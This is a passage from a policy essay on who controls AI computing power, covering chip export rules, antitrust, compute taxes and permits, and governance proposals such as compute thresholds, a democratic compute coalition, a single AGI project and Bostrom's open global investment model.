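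In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to most of the world. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 allies that could buy freely and about 120 countries with caps, while adversaries such as China and Russia could buy nothing. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay by the law student Shivam Kumar, puts the cap at about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 through 2027. A government could double its cap by agreeing to align its export controls with America's. Even the doubled cap was about 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

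The AI Diffusion rule gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of its requirements (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it (Snyder, 2025, *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*). Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule.

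Policy on China also changed several times. In 2025 the administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with earlier limits, then allowed them after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell the more powerful H200 to China. The bureau would now consider each application instead of presuming refusal, but only if the exporter certified that the sale would not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for Americans. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of that chip's shipments to American customers.

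The latest rule came into force on 19 November 2026, three days after the bureau filed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
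- They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.
- The rule formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after the administration stopped enforcing it.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small data centre by current standards.

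### Who may hold compute outside the United States

Besides keeping chips from China, these rules can affect who owns chips in other countries. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American hyperscaler each want to build a data centre near Kuala Lumpur with 10,000 advanced chips. The Malaysian company's supplier needs a licence from Washington. The hyperscaler's supplier may not need one, because the November rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent, though the supplier must report the sale. If Washington refuses the first licence, Malaysia may still end up with just as many chips, but an American company will own them.

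The exemption has a reasonable purpose, because an American parent company is easier to inspect and punish. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, says that American investigators have been examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, in an inquiry into chip diversion to China. Still, the exemption adds to concentrated ownership.

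A foreign government can't easily avoid these rules by buying elsewhere. Kumar explains that the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which means nearly all advanced chips. A foreign company that disobeys may lose access to American suppliers and customers. A government also can't appeal its classification to any international body. Singapore's response to the November rule shows how little it can do alone. The government defended its reputation and began talking to American officials about the details (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

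Washington can act quickly because American law exempts export rules from the usual requirement of public notice before they take effect. That speed also makes policy unstable. Within two years, a Malaysian company planning a data centre faced a national cap, then no cap, then a licence requirement. The agencies also disagree. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen such a rule written outside the bureau.

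Smuggling also limits what export policy can do. The Indian newspaper Jagran (2026), drawing on Washington Post reporting, describes traders in Shenzhen openly selling banned Nvidia chips. Export policy can still keep compute away from people much more easily than it can supply them, because a licence only permits a sale. If Washington approves a Brazilian university's order, the university still has to wait behind larger customers.

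### Competition law

American competition law could in principle be used to break up companies, block mergers or forbid exclusive contracts. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to compute. The FTC had also reportedly opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI business, in late 2024, and the investigation continued after Donald Trump returned to office. In March 2025, however, the Justice Department dropped a request in its case over Google's search monopoly that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic.

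None of these steps changed who holds compute, and the law is poorly suited to doing so quickly. It forbids certain ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, but it doesn't forbid being large. Former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler has said that three companies control two-thirds of American cloud compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists*. That averages about 22% each, far below the share courts usually call a monopoly.

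Antitrust cases also take years. In November 2025, almost five years after the FTC sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, a judge ruled that Meta was not a monopoly. The Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* cites the ruling as evidence that acquisitions are hard to challenge long after companies complete them. If the world's compute kept growing threefold a year, it would be 243 times as large after five years, and evidence from the start of a case would describe a tiny part of the industry. Baer and Wheeler (2026) conclude in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets.

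Some people don't want faster enforcement. Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, thinks the warning that a few dominant firms will stifle innovation is mostly wrong, and prefers the Trump administration's approach to what he sees as the Biden administration's hostility to size. He may be right about innovation, since large research budgets help. But faster progress wouldn't resolve concerns about domination or a seizure of power, and competition law isn't designed to address them either.

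Merger review is more promising because it happens before a deal closes. It could matter most if the AI boom ends in a bust. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into larger systems.

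This could happen with compute. Neoclouds borrow heavily against their customers' contracts, so if a large customer stopped paying, lenders might have to sell the chips and buildings. Hyperscalers would be among the few buyers with enough cash. If companies that owned 10% of the world's compute failed and the five hyperscalers bought all of that compute, their share would rise from 71% to 81%. American merger law sometimes allows a company to buy a failing rival that has no other acceptable buyer, so the hyperscalers could defend the purchases by arguing that nobody else wanted the assets.

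A bust would hurt the hyperscalers too, and cheap second-hand chips could be a rare opportunity for public bodies. The effect on the distribution of compute would depend partly on who had prepared. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (Sherer, 2026) urges governments to prepare now to refuse bailouts. Refusing would avoid rewarding reckless investment, but if a government let a neocloud fail without a plan for its chips, the largest buyer might end up with them.

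### Government purchases and ordinary taxes

Governments also affect the distribution of compute by buying it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together these could total at most $800 million, or 0.25% of the $320 billion that four hyperscalers were spending that year by Phenomenal World's count. The government is too small a customer to reshape the market through spending alone. It could do more by adding conditions to new contracts, for example by buying only from suppliers that reserve some capacity for universities. But in this case it bought from companies that already had a great deal of compute.

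Tax law changes more slowly, because Congress has to agree. In July 2025, Congress permanently restored a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $1 billion of servers can cut that year's tax bill by $210 million, instead of spreading the saving over several years. A start-up with no profits has to wait for the benefit, and a university that pays no income tax gets nothing. The rule probably benefits investment in many ways, but it most immediately helps companies that are already rich.

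The US government has also tried a levy on chips. Under the H200 arrangement, exporters had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect 25% of the sale, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This suggests that officials can tax chips at the border. But the levy did nothing for people with little compute, because it applied only to certain exports and the money went to the government.

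### Taxes on compute and permits to build it

A government could tax compute more broadly and share out the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares this with several other policies in a simple economic model. In the model, production needs both thinking, which people or AI can do, and physical capital, which includes compute and robots. Once AI can do every essential task, thinking becomes plentiful and physical capital becomes the bottleneck. The share of income going to owners of physical capital then approaches 100%, so inequality depends almost entirely on who receives that income.

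Suppose the government taxes capital income at a rate *τ* and pays everyone an equal share of the proceeds. If no owners are foreign, their formula for the long run reduces to

variance of incomes = (1 − *τ*)² × variance of capital incomes

where each person's income is measured relative to the average. For example, imagine that one person owns all the compute and earns $100 from it, while another earns nothing. A 50% tax raises $50, and each person gets $25 back. They end up with $75 and $25. The gap has halved, and the variance has fallen by three-quarters.

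The first person still owns all the chips and can decide who uses them. Growiec and his co-authors state explicitly that this kind of tax changes incomes but not ownership. It could address much of the complaint about fair shares while doing little about domination. A tax could reduce concentration directly if its rate rose steeply with how much compute a company held, but the model uses a flat rate.

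"State-issued compute" sounds like a more radical idea, in which the government hands out computing time. In the proposal that Growiec and colleagues examine, the state instead issues permits to build compute. Larsen and colleagues suggested this in 2026 as part of a plan in which countries agree to cap their total production of compute and robots. It would work as follows:

1. Governments set the cap and create permits for that amount.
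2. Companies bid for the permits, and the highest bidders get them.
3. Companies can trade permits afterwards, as they do with permits for carbon emissions.
4. Governments pay the revenue to all citizens as an equal dividend.

In the model, this is equivalent to a tax on compute with an equal payment to everyone, but it would be harder to evade because a company pays before it builds. Since the permits go to the highest bidders, the largest companies would probably buy most of them. To disperse control, a government would have to add another measure, such as a limit on how many permits one company may hold.

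Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital, is the only policy in the comparison that changes ownership itself. In one version, large companies have to transfer some of their stock to a public fund, and every citizen has an equal claim on it. People couldn't sell these claims, because sales would soon concentrate ownership again. But owning shares doesn't by itself give people control over chips. If millions of people each held a tiny claim without a vote, managers would still make the decisions. If the fund voted on everyone's behalf, whoever ran it would gain a lot of power.

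Companies can move capital abroad, which can weaken all these policies. If one country taxes compute heavily, developers can rent it in another, so the policies work best when countries coordinate. Taxes on land and electricity are easier to collect because land can't move and electricity is easy to measure. A tax on tokens falls on the use of AI software. It might reduce inequality at first, but in the model, software's share of income shrinks towards zero and the tax loses its effect.

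The model is a reasonable guide to what each tax would change and in which direction, but it doesn't estimate amounts, and a finance minister couldn't use it to set a rate in 2027. It leaves out how markets and people's choices respond to policy, and its most striking results concern a future in which AI does everything.

### China's government and chipmakers

Chips reach China legally only if both governments agree. Phenomenal World reports that in 2025, after the US commerce secretary spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H20, and a regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Washington licensed some sales of the H200, but Nvidia stopped shipping it in November 2026 because of Beijing's import restrictions, according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026).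 AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the halt has raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement.

Restricting chip imports takes effect almost at once and leaves Chinese developers with less compute for now. China will probably benefit later, as local chipmakers gain customers they might otherwise have lost to Nvidia. If those chipmakers succeed, other countries could have a second source of advanced chips, which would weaken both Nvidia's position and the US government's power over who holds compute abroad.

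China will probably take years to become a second major supplier of AI compute. Its chipmakers can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines because the Dutch government has never licensed their sale to China. Phenomenal World put China's expected AI spending for 2025 at $98 billion, less than a third of what four American companies were spending, and reported that many new Chinese data centres stood partly idle. A second supplier wouldn't necessarily make poorer countries independent, since the United States and China both mostly offer leased access, but having a choice of suppliers would help those countries bargain.

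Chinese officials can also influence American chip policy by putting pressure on Washington, though their aim is hardly to spread compute more widely. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, minerals that many high-technology industries need, and suspended the controls for a year after the two presidents reached a truce.

### Suppliers of scarce parts

When demand exceeds supply, chip companies mostly fill orders that customers placed long before, often with money paid in advance, though they could auction their output each month instead. Huang told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready. Avoiding unready data centres is sensible because it keeps chips from sitting unused, but it also means that companies that already have power and buildings get chips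 sooner, which helps them stay ahead.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to favour a wider range of buyers, because Google and Amazon design chips that compete with its own. If it redirected 5% of its data-centre sales to universities and public bodies, they would receive about $5.4 billion of equipment each quarter. Nvidia could start within a few quarters, once it had met its existing commitments, but the new customers would need funding and somewhere to house the chips.

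TSMC's choices matter at an earlier stage, because it makes chips for designers and rarely deals with the people who use them. It could help create competitors to Nvidia and Google by reserving some capacity for new designers, though the memory makers would have to do the same. US law limits TSMC's choices too. Morrison Foerster explains that US rules presume certain advanced chips are for data centres, and therefore controlled, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to show this for designers that the US government hasn't approved.

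ASML would take the longest to change the distribution of compute. More lithography machines would eventually allow more chip factories, but ASML's suppliers limit how fast it can build the machines, and a chipmaker needs years to turn them into a working factory. The added supply also wouldn't disperse compute by itself if the same few customers had already paid for it.

### Hyperscalers and frontier developers

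Hyperscalers can change the distribution faster than anyone except governments, since they can offer uncommitted capacity to a new customer within weeks. They also decide how long a lease lasts and whether a customer can renew it. They have little financial reason to favour small customers, because they can profit from renting to OpenAI, Anthropic or a start-up. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud companies are in the best position to win from AI because growing demand for AI increases demand for their clouds.

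Investing in developers strengthens this position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hyperscaler invests $10 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $8 billion of it on the hyperscaler's cloud. Most of the money comes back as revenue, and the hyperscaler also gets a customer that can't easily leave and an ownership stake, which a university couldn't offer.

Developers, however, have some power over their cloud providers. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services and that it would give up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. The new terms weakened Microsoft's control over OpenAI by letting it use other clouds without asking Microsoft first. But they also reserved a very large amount of future capacity for a single customer.

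Frontier developers mostly affect the distribution of compute by signing contracts for capacity years before it is built. These contracts may affect other customers for five years or more. Developers could leave room for others by signing shorter leases or subletting part of their capacity on public terms. However, their rivals' spending limits how much they are willing to give up, and the lenders who finance new data centres prefer long leases.

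Existing contracts matter less than they seem to, because the industry is growing so fast. If the world's compute triples in a year, two-thirds of the compute at the end of that year is new. Suppose the five hyperscalers keep everything they own but buy only half of what the world adds. With today's total counted as 1, their share after a year would be

(0.71 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 3 = 0.57

or 57%, down from 71%. Nobody would have to surrender a chip. Buyers have already reserved much of the next year's output, so a change this large would probably take longer. Still, anyone who says that the distribution is fixed needs to explain why the new chips must go to the same companies as the old ones.

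### The causes of concentration and who can alter them

Most causes of concentration are soft constraints, but few actors can change more than one or two of them. The times below are rough estimates. The "will" row covers cases where someone could act now but has decided not to.

| Cause | Who can alter it | How long it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication capacity | TSMC, memory makers and ASML; governments and large customers that pay for factories | A few quarters to redirect output; two to five years to add a factory |
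| Power | Utilities, grid regulators, governments and data-centre builders | Months to reassign an existing connection; several years to build new supply |
| Economies of scale | Nobody can abolish them; smaller users can pool their demand, and researchers can find methods that need less compute | One to three years to set up a shared facility; unpredictable for research |
| Contracts | Hyperscalers, developers and their lenders; legislators, for terms that the law can forbid | Weeks for new contracts; often five years or more for old ones to expire |
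| Licences | The US government for exports; China's government for its own imports | Days to months |
| Will | Company boards, ministers and legislators; shareholders and voters, who can replace them | One meeting for a board; up to several years for voters |

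## Governance proposals that take the distribution as given

People who design rules for AI usually start from the current distribution of compute, but their attitudes to it can differ. A regulator who plans to inspect five companies because it expects them to own most of the chips in 2028 is predicting concentration. A government that rents from those companies until its own data centre opens accepts concentration temporarily. Someone who argues that dangerous AI is safer in few hands endorses concentration.

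Predicting that concentration will continue, accepting it temporarily and endorsing it need different defences. A prediction only has to be accurate. Temporary acceptance needs some account of how it will end, and endorsement needs an argument that concentration is better than the alternatives. People can also shift from one attitude to another without noticing. For example, an agency that spends ten years learning to inspect five companies may come to see a sixth as a burden.

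### Concentration as a handle for regulation

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), an early and detailed case for governing AI through its hardware, argues that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone who has them can copy. Inspectors can detect a large cluster of chips by its size and power use. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. A few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain, so a rule that binds them reaches almost everyone.

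Sastry and colleagues discuss mechanisms that range from mild to severe. Cloud companies could report customers who train very large models. An international registry could record who holds each advanced chip. At the severe end, a lock could block a very large training run until several parties approve it. The nineteen co-authors, five of them then at OpenAI, disagree about which of these would be desirable, and they list the centralisation of power among the risks.

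This approach depends mostly on concentration in making chips, not in owning them. Sastry and colleagues point to chip design, lithography and fabrication. If fifty companies owned the world's AI chips in equal shares, TSMC would still make nearly all of them, and a registry could record each chip as it left the factory. A government can therefore regulate compute through chip production and spread ownership at the same time. Reporting by cloud companies is a partial exception, since a regulator can supervise four companies much more easily than four hundred.

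Sastry and colleagues count redistribution among the possible uses of compute governance, because a government that can direct chips away from dangerous projects can also direct them towards universities or poorer countries. Their proposals therefore assume a concentrated supply chain without endorsing concentrated ownership, and the effect on inequality depends on how governments use their control over chips. So far, American export controls have mostly restricted access to chips. Compute governance could also entrench concentration, since officials whose powers depend on there being only one advanced foundry have some reason to oppose a second, particularly in a country where they have no authority.

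### Training thresholds

Legislators have mostly chosen a mild version of this idea, in which a developer's duties depend on how many operations it used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

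Both thresholds used to be reasonable proxies for the frontier, but California's is becoming a poor one. GPT-6 Astra, trained with an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, is well above both. But Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, so California's definition probably misses some models that were among the world's best when released. The European threshold probably still covers them, but it also covers models trained with about a hundredth of Astra's compute. Ten thousand H100s running at peak speed would cross it in six days.

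Better algorithms will keep weakening any fixed compute threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, in 2029. A developer could then build a model as capable as today's frontier models without crossing either threshold. Sastry and colleagues anticipated this problem and also warned that some narrow models could be dangerous even with very little compute.

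A training compute threshold does not measure how many copies of a model a company can run after training, though that capacity gives the largest holders of compute much of their advantage. California partly makes up for this by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Neither law redistributes compute. Developers above the threshold must assess and report risks but remain as large as before. Small developers avoid most of the compliance cost, which helps challengers a little.

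### A coalition of democracies

In 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) starts from this inequality and proposes that the United States lead a loose network of democracies that would speed up approval of one another's data centres, secure scarce materials together, and agree on common rules for transparency and incident reporting.

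Their case relies on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over twelve years. In the United States, the centre is worth roughly $10 billion to its owner, and a one-year delay costs $543 million. That is more than the owner would lose if electricity prices doubled ($441 million) or if typical state tax incentives disappeared ($338 million). They estimate that it takes 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. If India could build a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second among the ten countries. They call these results tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private.

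Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the delays "are not laws of nature" but policy choices, and they advise governments to shorten them instead of paying subsidies. In the language of feasibility, they treat slow permits as a soft constraint. They don't question ownership in the same way. The data centre in their model belongs to a hyperscaler that pays for it from its own cash flow. If Germany cut eighteen months from its timeline, it would probably host more chips, but Amazon or Microsoft might well own them.

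They recognise that a data centre Microsoft builds in Kenya is still largely foreign-operated, and that Kenya would not automatically control the models inside it. But a host country can tax the owner, inspect the site and set conditions. They add that even a single-digit share of world supply would give a country leverage if it could credibly take the chips offline, much as oil gives leverage to members of OPEC. If the country used that leverage, however, companies would probably build their next data centre elsewhere.

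A government has a better opportunity before construction, when it can bargain by offering to speed up the project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest asking for clean energy, investment in the grid or tax commitments in return. A government could also ask for compute. By their estimate, a new 100-megawatt centre at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, so reserving 5% of it for universities would cost the owner about $120 million a year. A one-year head start, worth $543 million, would cover that cost for about four and a half years. This calculation ignores discounting and falling prices, but it suggests that governments could reduce inequality in access without spending much public money.

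Without such conditions, the coalition would probably narrow the gap between the United States and its allies but leave the gap between large and small companies about the same. It would deliberately widen the gap between democracies and authoritarian states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues openly endorse that inequality because they think authoritarian governments would use AI for repression and hide accidents. They are more reserved about allies' dependence on Washington, calling worries about American reliability understandable but American technology, capital and leadership indispensable.

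*Programmable Sovereignty* proposes instead that countries other than the United States and China accept their dependence for a time and pool enough compute to make it reversible. Each would contribute what it does best, and none would try to build a complete supply chain. But by the figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, all of these countries together hosted only about 11% of the world's advanced AI compute in 2025 (Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is closer to 18%), and American companies own some of that.

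### A single project

Other proposals would have only one organisation develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. That organisation might be a national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, or an international one.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project based on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. The paper attributes most of the benefit to giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and to preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The plan also avoids locking in major decisions where possible.

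Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for temporarily accepting an inequality. Votes depended on how much each country invested in the network and used it, so the United States dominated at first, but other countries gradually gained power. An AGI project might not develop in the same way. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build superintelligence might quickly disarm other military powers and stop anyone else from building it. The project could then choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. If that is right, a treaty that promises other countries more votes later depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge before then.

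A single project therefore increases concentration and probably makes it much harder to undo. Its supporters can reply that one accountable monopoly is safer than several companies racing each other. That may be true, but the reply endorses concentration and depends on the monopoly actually being accountable. The original Manhattan Project gives reason to doubt that it would be, since only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the project and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

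### Shares for everyone

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes a model that leaves AGI development to companies and lets people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly fits this model. He is not highly confident in it, and developed it so that people could compare it with other options.

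One objection to selling shares is that poor people could buy few or none. Bostrom responds by asking, "compared to what?" He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for world stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. By this measure, selling shares would spread ownership more equally than American nationalisation.

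The same arithmetic is less kind to his model when the alternative is international. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own a project equally and everyone else owns nothing,

Gini = 1 − *p*

A project that belonged equally to the citizens of countries with 15% of the world's population would score 0.85, which means its ownership would be more equal than that of the stock market. Bostrom could reply that governments would need years to set up such a project and that today's powerful companies and investors would resist it. He may be right, but these objections concern feasibility rather than fairness.

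Shares in profits are also different from votes. Anthropic's prospectus, filed when it moved to go public in October 2026, offered an example of wide share ownership in a leading developer. It set out five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each public share carries one vote, but seven people together hold 50.1% of the voting power (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

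Suppose that everyone else's votes were spread as unequally as stocks in general, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91. Counting the seven founders' majority, the coefficient for votes would be

1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91) ≈ 0.955

which is almost exactly Bostrom's figure for nationalisation. Popular AI notes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, which is a fair reason for it. Bostrom also allows for founders' shares with extra votes, though he would ideally spread both votes and profits widely. But this example suggests that a company can sell shares to the whole world and give buyers almost no say in who gets its compute.

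Some parts of his model would make concentration harder to undo, because a later government that wanted to disperse compute would have lost many of the tools for doing so. The host government would commit itself not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes on it, ideally through laws and treaties. The company could put data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. In the version with one leading company, the government could also limit rivals' access to chips and waive antitrust enforcement while the company bought its competitors.

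Bostrom's reason for these guarantees is that foreign powers may race less hard if they can trust their investment in someone else's project. One of his suggestions would also disperse control. Several countries could hold digital keys to the company's data centres, which would stop running unless enough of those countries kept sending approval. This would give foreign governments power over compute they don't own, and seems more useful to them than ordinary shares.

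### The declarations of late 2026

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which opens by stating a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all." The signatories promise common methods for testing frontier models, independent evaluation where appropriate, ways to shut models down, and shared warnings about serious incidents. The text does not address compute or who holds it. It comes closest to the subject where the developers recognise the benefits of open-weight models and where all the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests.

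"Widely available" AI would partly answer the complaint about fair shares, but a company that makes a service available to everyone can still withdraw it. Several signatories could have promised more, since OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of compute and Microsoft is one of the five hyperscalers that own the most. The other four did not sign, and neither did the United States or China. The French safety group CeSIA has said that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

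Three weeks later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. None of them concerns the distribution of compute. Burnham did say that elected governments should shape AI's future, and offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. This would spread knowledge about testing models, but not the means to build them.

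A safety agreement can leave out distribution without endorsing the present one. Negotiators may reasonably want a short text that many countries can sign. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the compact needs the United States and China to join, and a clause about sharing chips could deter both. Both agreements would probably leave the inequality roughly unchanged. But governments haven't agreed on the compact yet, so they could still add a provision on access to compute, or at least a commitment to discuss it later.

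### A check on what a proposal assumes

A reader can find out a good deal about a proposal by asking three questions:

1. Who has to adapt to the unequal distribution?
2. Could the people the proposal addresses change that distribution?
3. Is there a date or condition for reviewing the arrangement?

| Proposal | Who has to adapt | Could those addressed change the distribution? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
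| Compute as a handle (Sastry and colleagues) | Holders of large clusters | Governments and companies can change parts of it | Periodic review of which technologies to control |
| Training thresholds | Developers above the line | Legislators can, though these laws don't try to | Yearly recommendations in California from 2027; the European Commission can change its line |
| Compute Coalition (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | Allies with slow permits and grids | Allies can change where new chips go; Washington can change more | No fixed date for the coalition; a warning against decades-long tax breaks |
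| Open global investment (Bostrom) | People and states without a leading developer, who may buy shares | The host government and the companies can | Meant for the period before full superintelligence |
| Paris Call | Frontier developers, on safety only | Some of the companies can; most of the governments can do little alone | None |
| Manchester Compact | Developers, on safety only | The United States and China can | Still open to negotiation |

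A proposal deserves the most suspicion when weak actors have to adapt even though powerful ones could act instead, and nobody is required to review the arrangement later. None of the six proposals fits that description perfectly, but the single-company version of Bostrom's model comes closest, because the host government would suppress competition while other countries adapted by investing.

The second question is a short version of Cohen's test, and the answer can differ between governments considering the same proposal. The Compute Coalition is reasonable advice for Finland, which can't do much about American ownership. But the US government shouldn't take American dominance as given, because its own licences and purchases help to maintain it.

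Review clauses vary a lot in quality. California's is fairly good because a state agency must consider every year whether the definitions still fit the technology, though it can only recommend changes. Bostrom's condition is much weaker than it looks. A useful review has to happen while other people can still refuse to continue, but the intermediate stage ends when superintelligence arrives, and by then the leading company's owners may be too powerful for anyone to renegotiate with them.

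### Waiting for fairer conditions

Someone negotiating a safety agreement may want to set these questions aside, because waiting for a fair distribution of compute may protect nobody, and people with no compute would suffer from an AI disaster along with everyone else. As an invented example, suppose the yearly risk of a serious disaster is 1% and a safety rule would halve it. Over five years, the risk would be about 4.9% without the rule and 2.5% with it. Delaying the rule for five years in the hope of fairer conditions would add about 2.4 percentage points of risk, and conditions might be no fairer at the end.

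This is a good argument for adopting a safety rule before anyone has solved the problem of distribution. It is a weaker argument for leaving distribution out altogether, because negotiators can often deal with both. What they lose by trying depends on how many signatories object. Imagine that a safety agreement has a 60% chance of success, which would fall to 45% if it included a duty to share compute. Counting the value of the safety rule as 1 and the value of sharing as *D*, negotiators should include the duty only if

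0.45 × (1 + *D*) > 0.60

so sharing must be worth at least a third as much as safety. A promise to review the distribution in three years would frighten fewer governments. If it reduced the chance of success only from 60% to 58%, it would be worth including even if its value were about 4% of the value of the safety rule.

Urgency is an even weaker justification for terms that make concentration permanent. A government can require incident reports from five companies this year and still break up, tax or outbid those companies later, but not easily if it has signed a treaty that forbids these measures. A company racing to build AGI is also badly placed to say there is no time for fairness, since it is helping to create the urgency.

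Bostrom's guarantees are the hardest case, because they reassure foreign investors only if they last. A guarantee that expired after five years unless both sides renewed it would let later governments disperse compute, but it would also make the shares less attractive and might do less to ease a race between states. Someone who thinks such a race is the greatest danger could reasonably accept a longer guarantee. Even a longer guarantee could protect investors' money without protecting the company's monopoly. Shares in a company that has to compete for chips would still be valuable, and governments could keep their promise to shareholders without waiving antitrust law.

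## What actors with limited power owe

A university, a small company or a middle-sized state might argue that it owes nothing over concentrated control of compute:

1. Nobody has a duty to do what they can't do.
2. No actor with limited power can disperse control over compute.
3. So no actor with limited power has a duty to do anything about it.

If this is right, only a few governments and companies have these duties, and everyone else is free to do nothing even when those few fail to act.

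The first premise is the principle that "ought" implies "can". Southwood mentions proposed exceptions, such as moral dilemmas and people whose bad character makes the right act infeasible for them, but these don't cover a university that is simply small, so it is fair to accept the premise here. The second premise is true almost by definition. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises show only that a university has no duty to disperse the world's compute. It could still have a duty to do smaller things within its power, such as rejecting an exclusive contract, asking other universities to bargain together, or building up its own strength, as a dynamic duty would require.

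The argument therefore also depends on the premise that an actor who can't produce the whole result owes no part of it. Several philosophers reject this premise, but they disagree about what smaller actors owe.

### When governments fail to act

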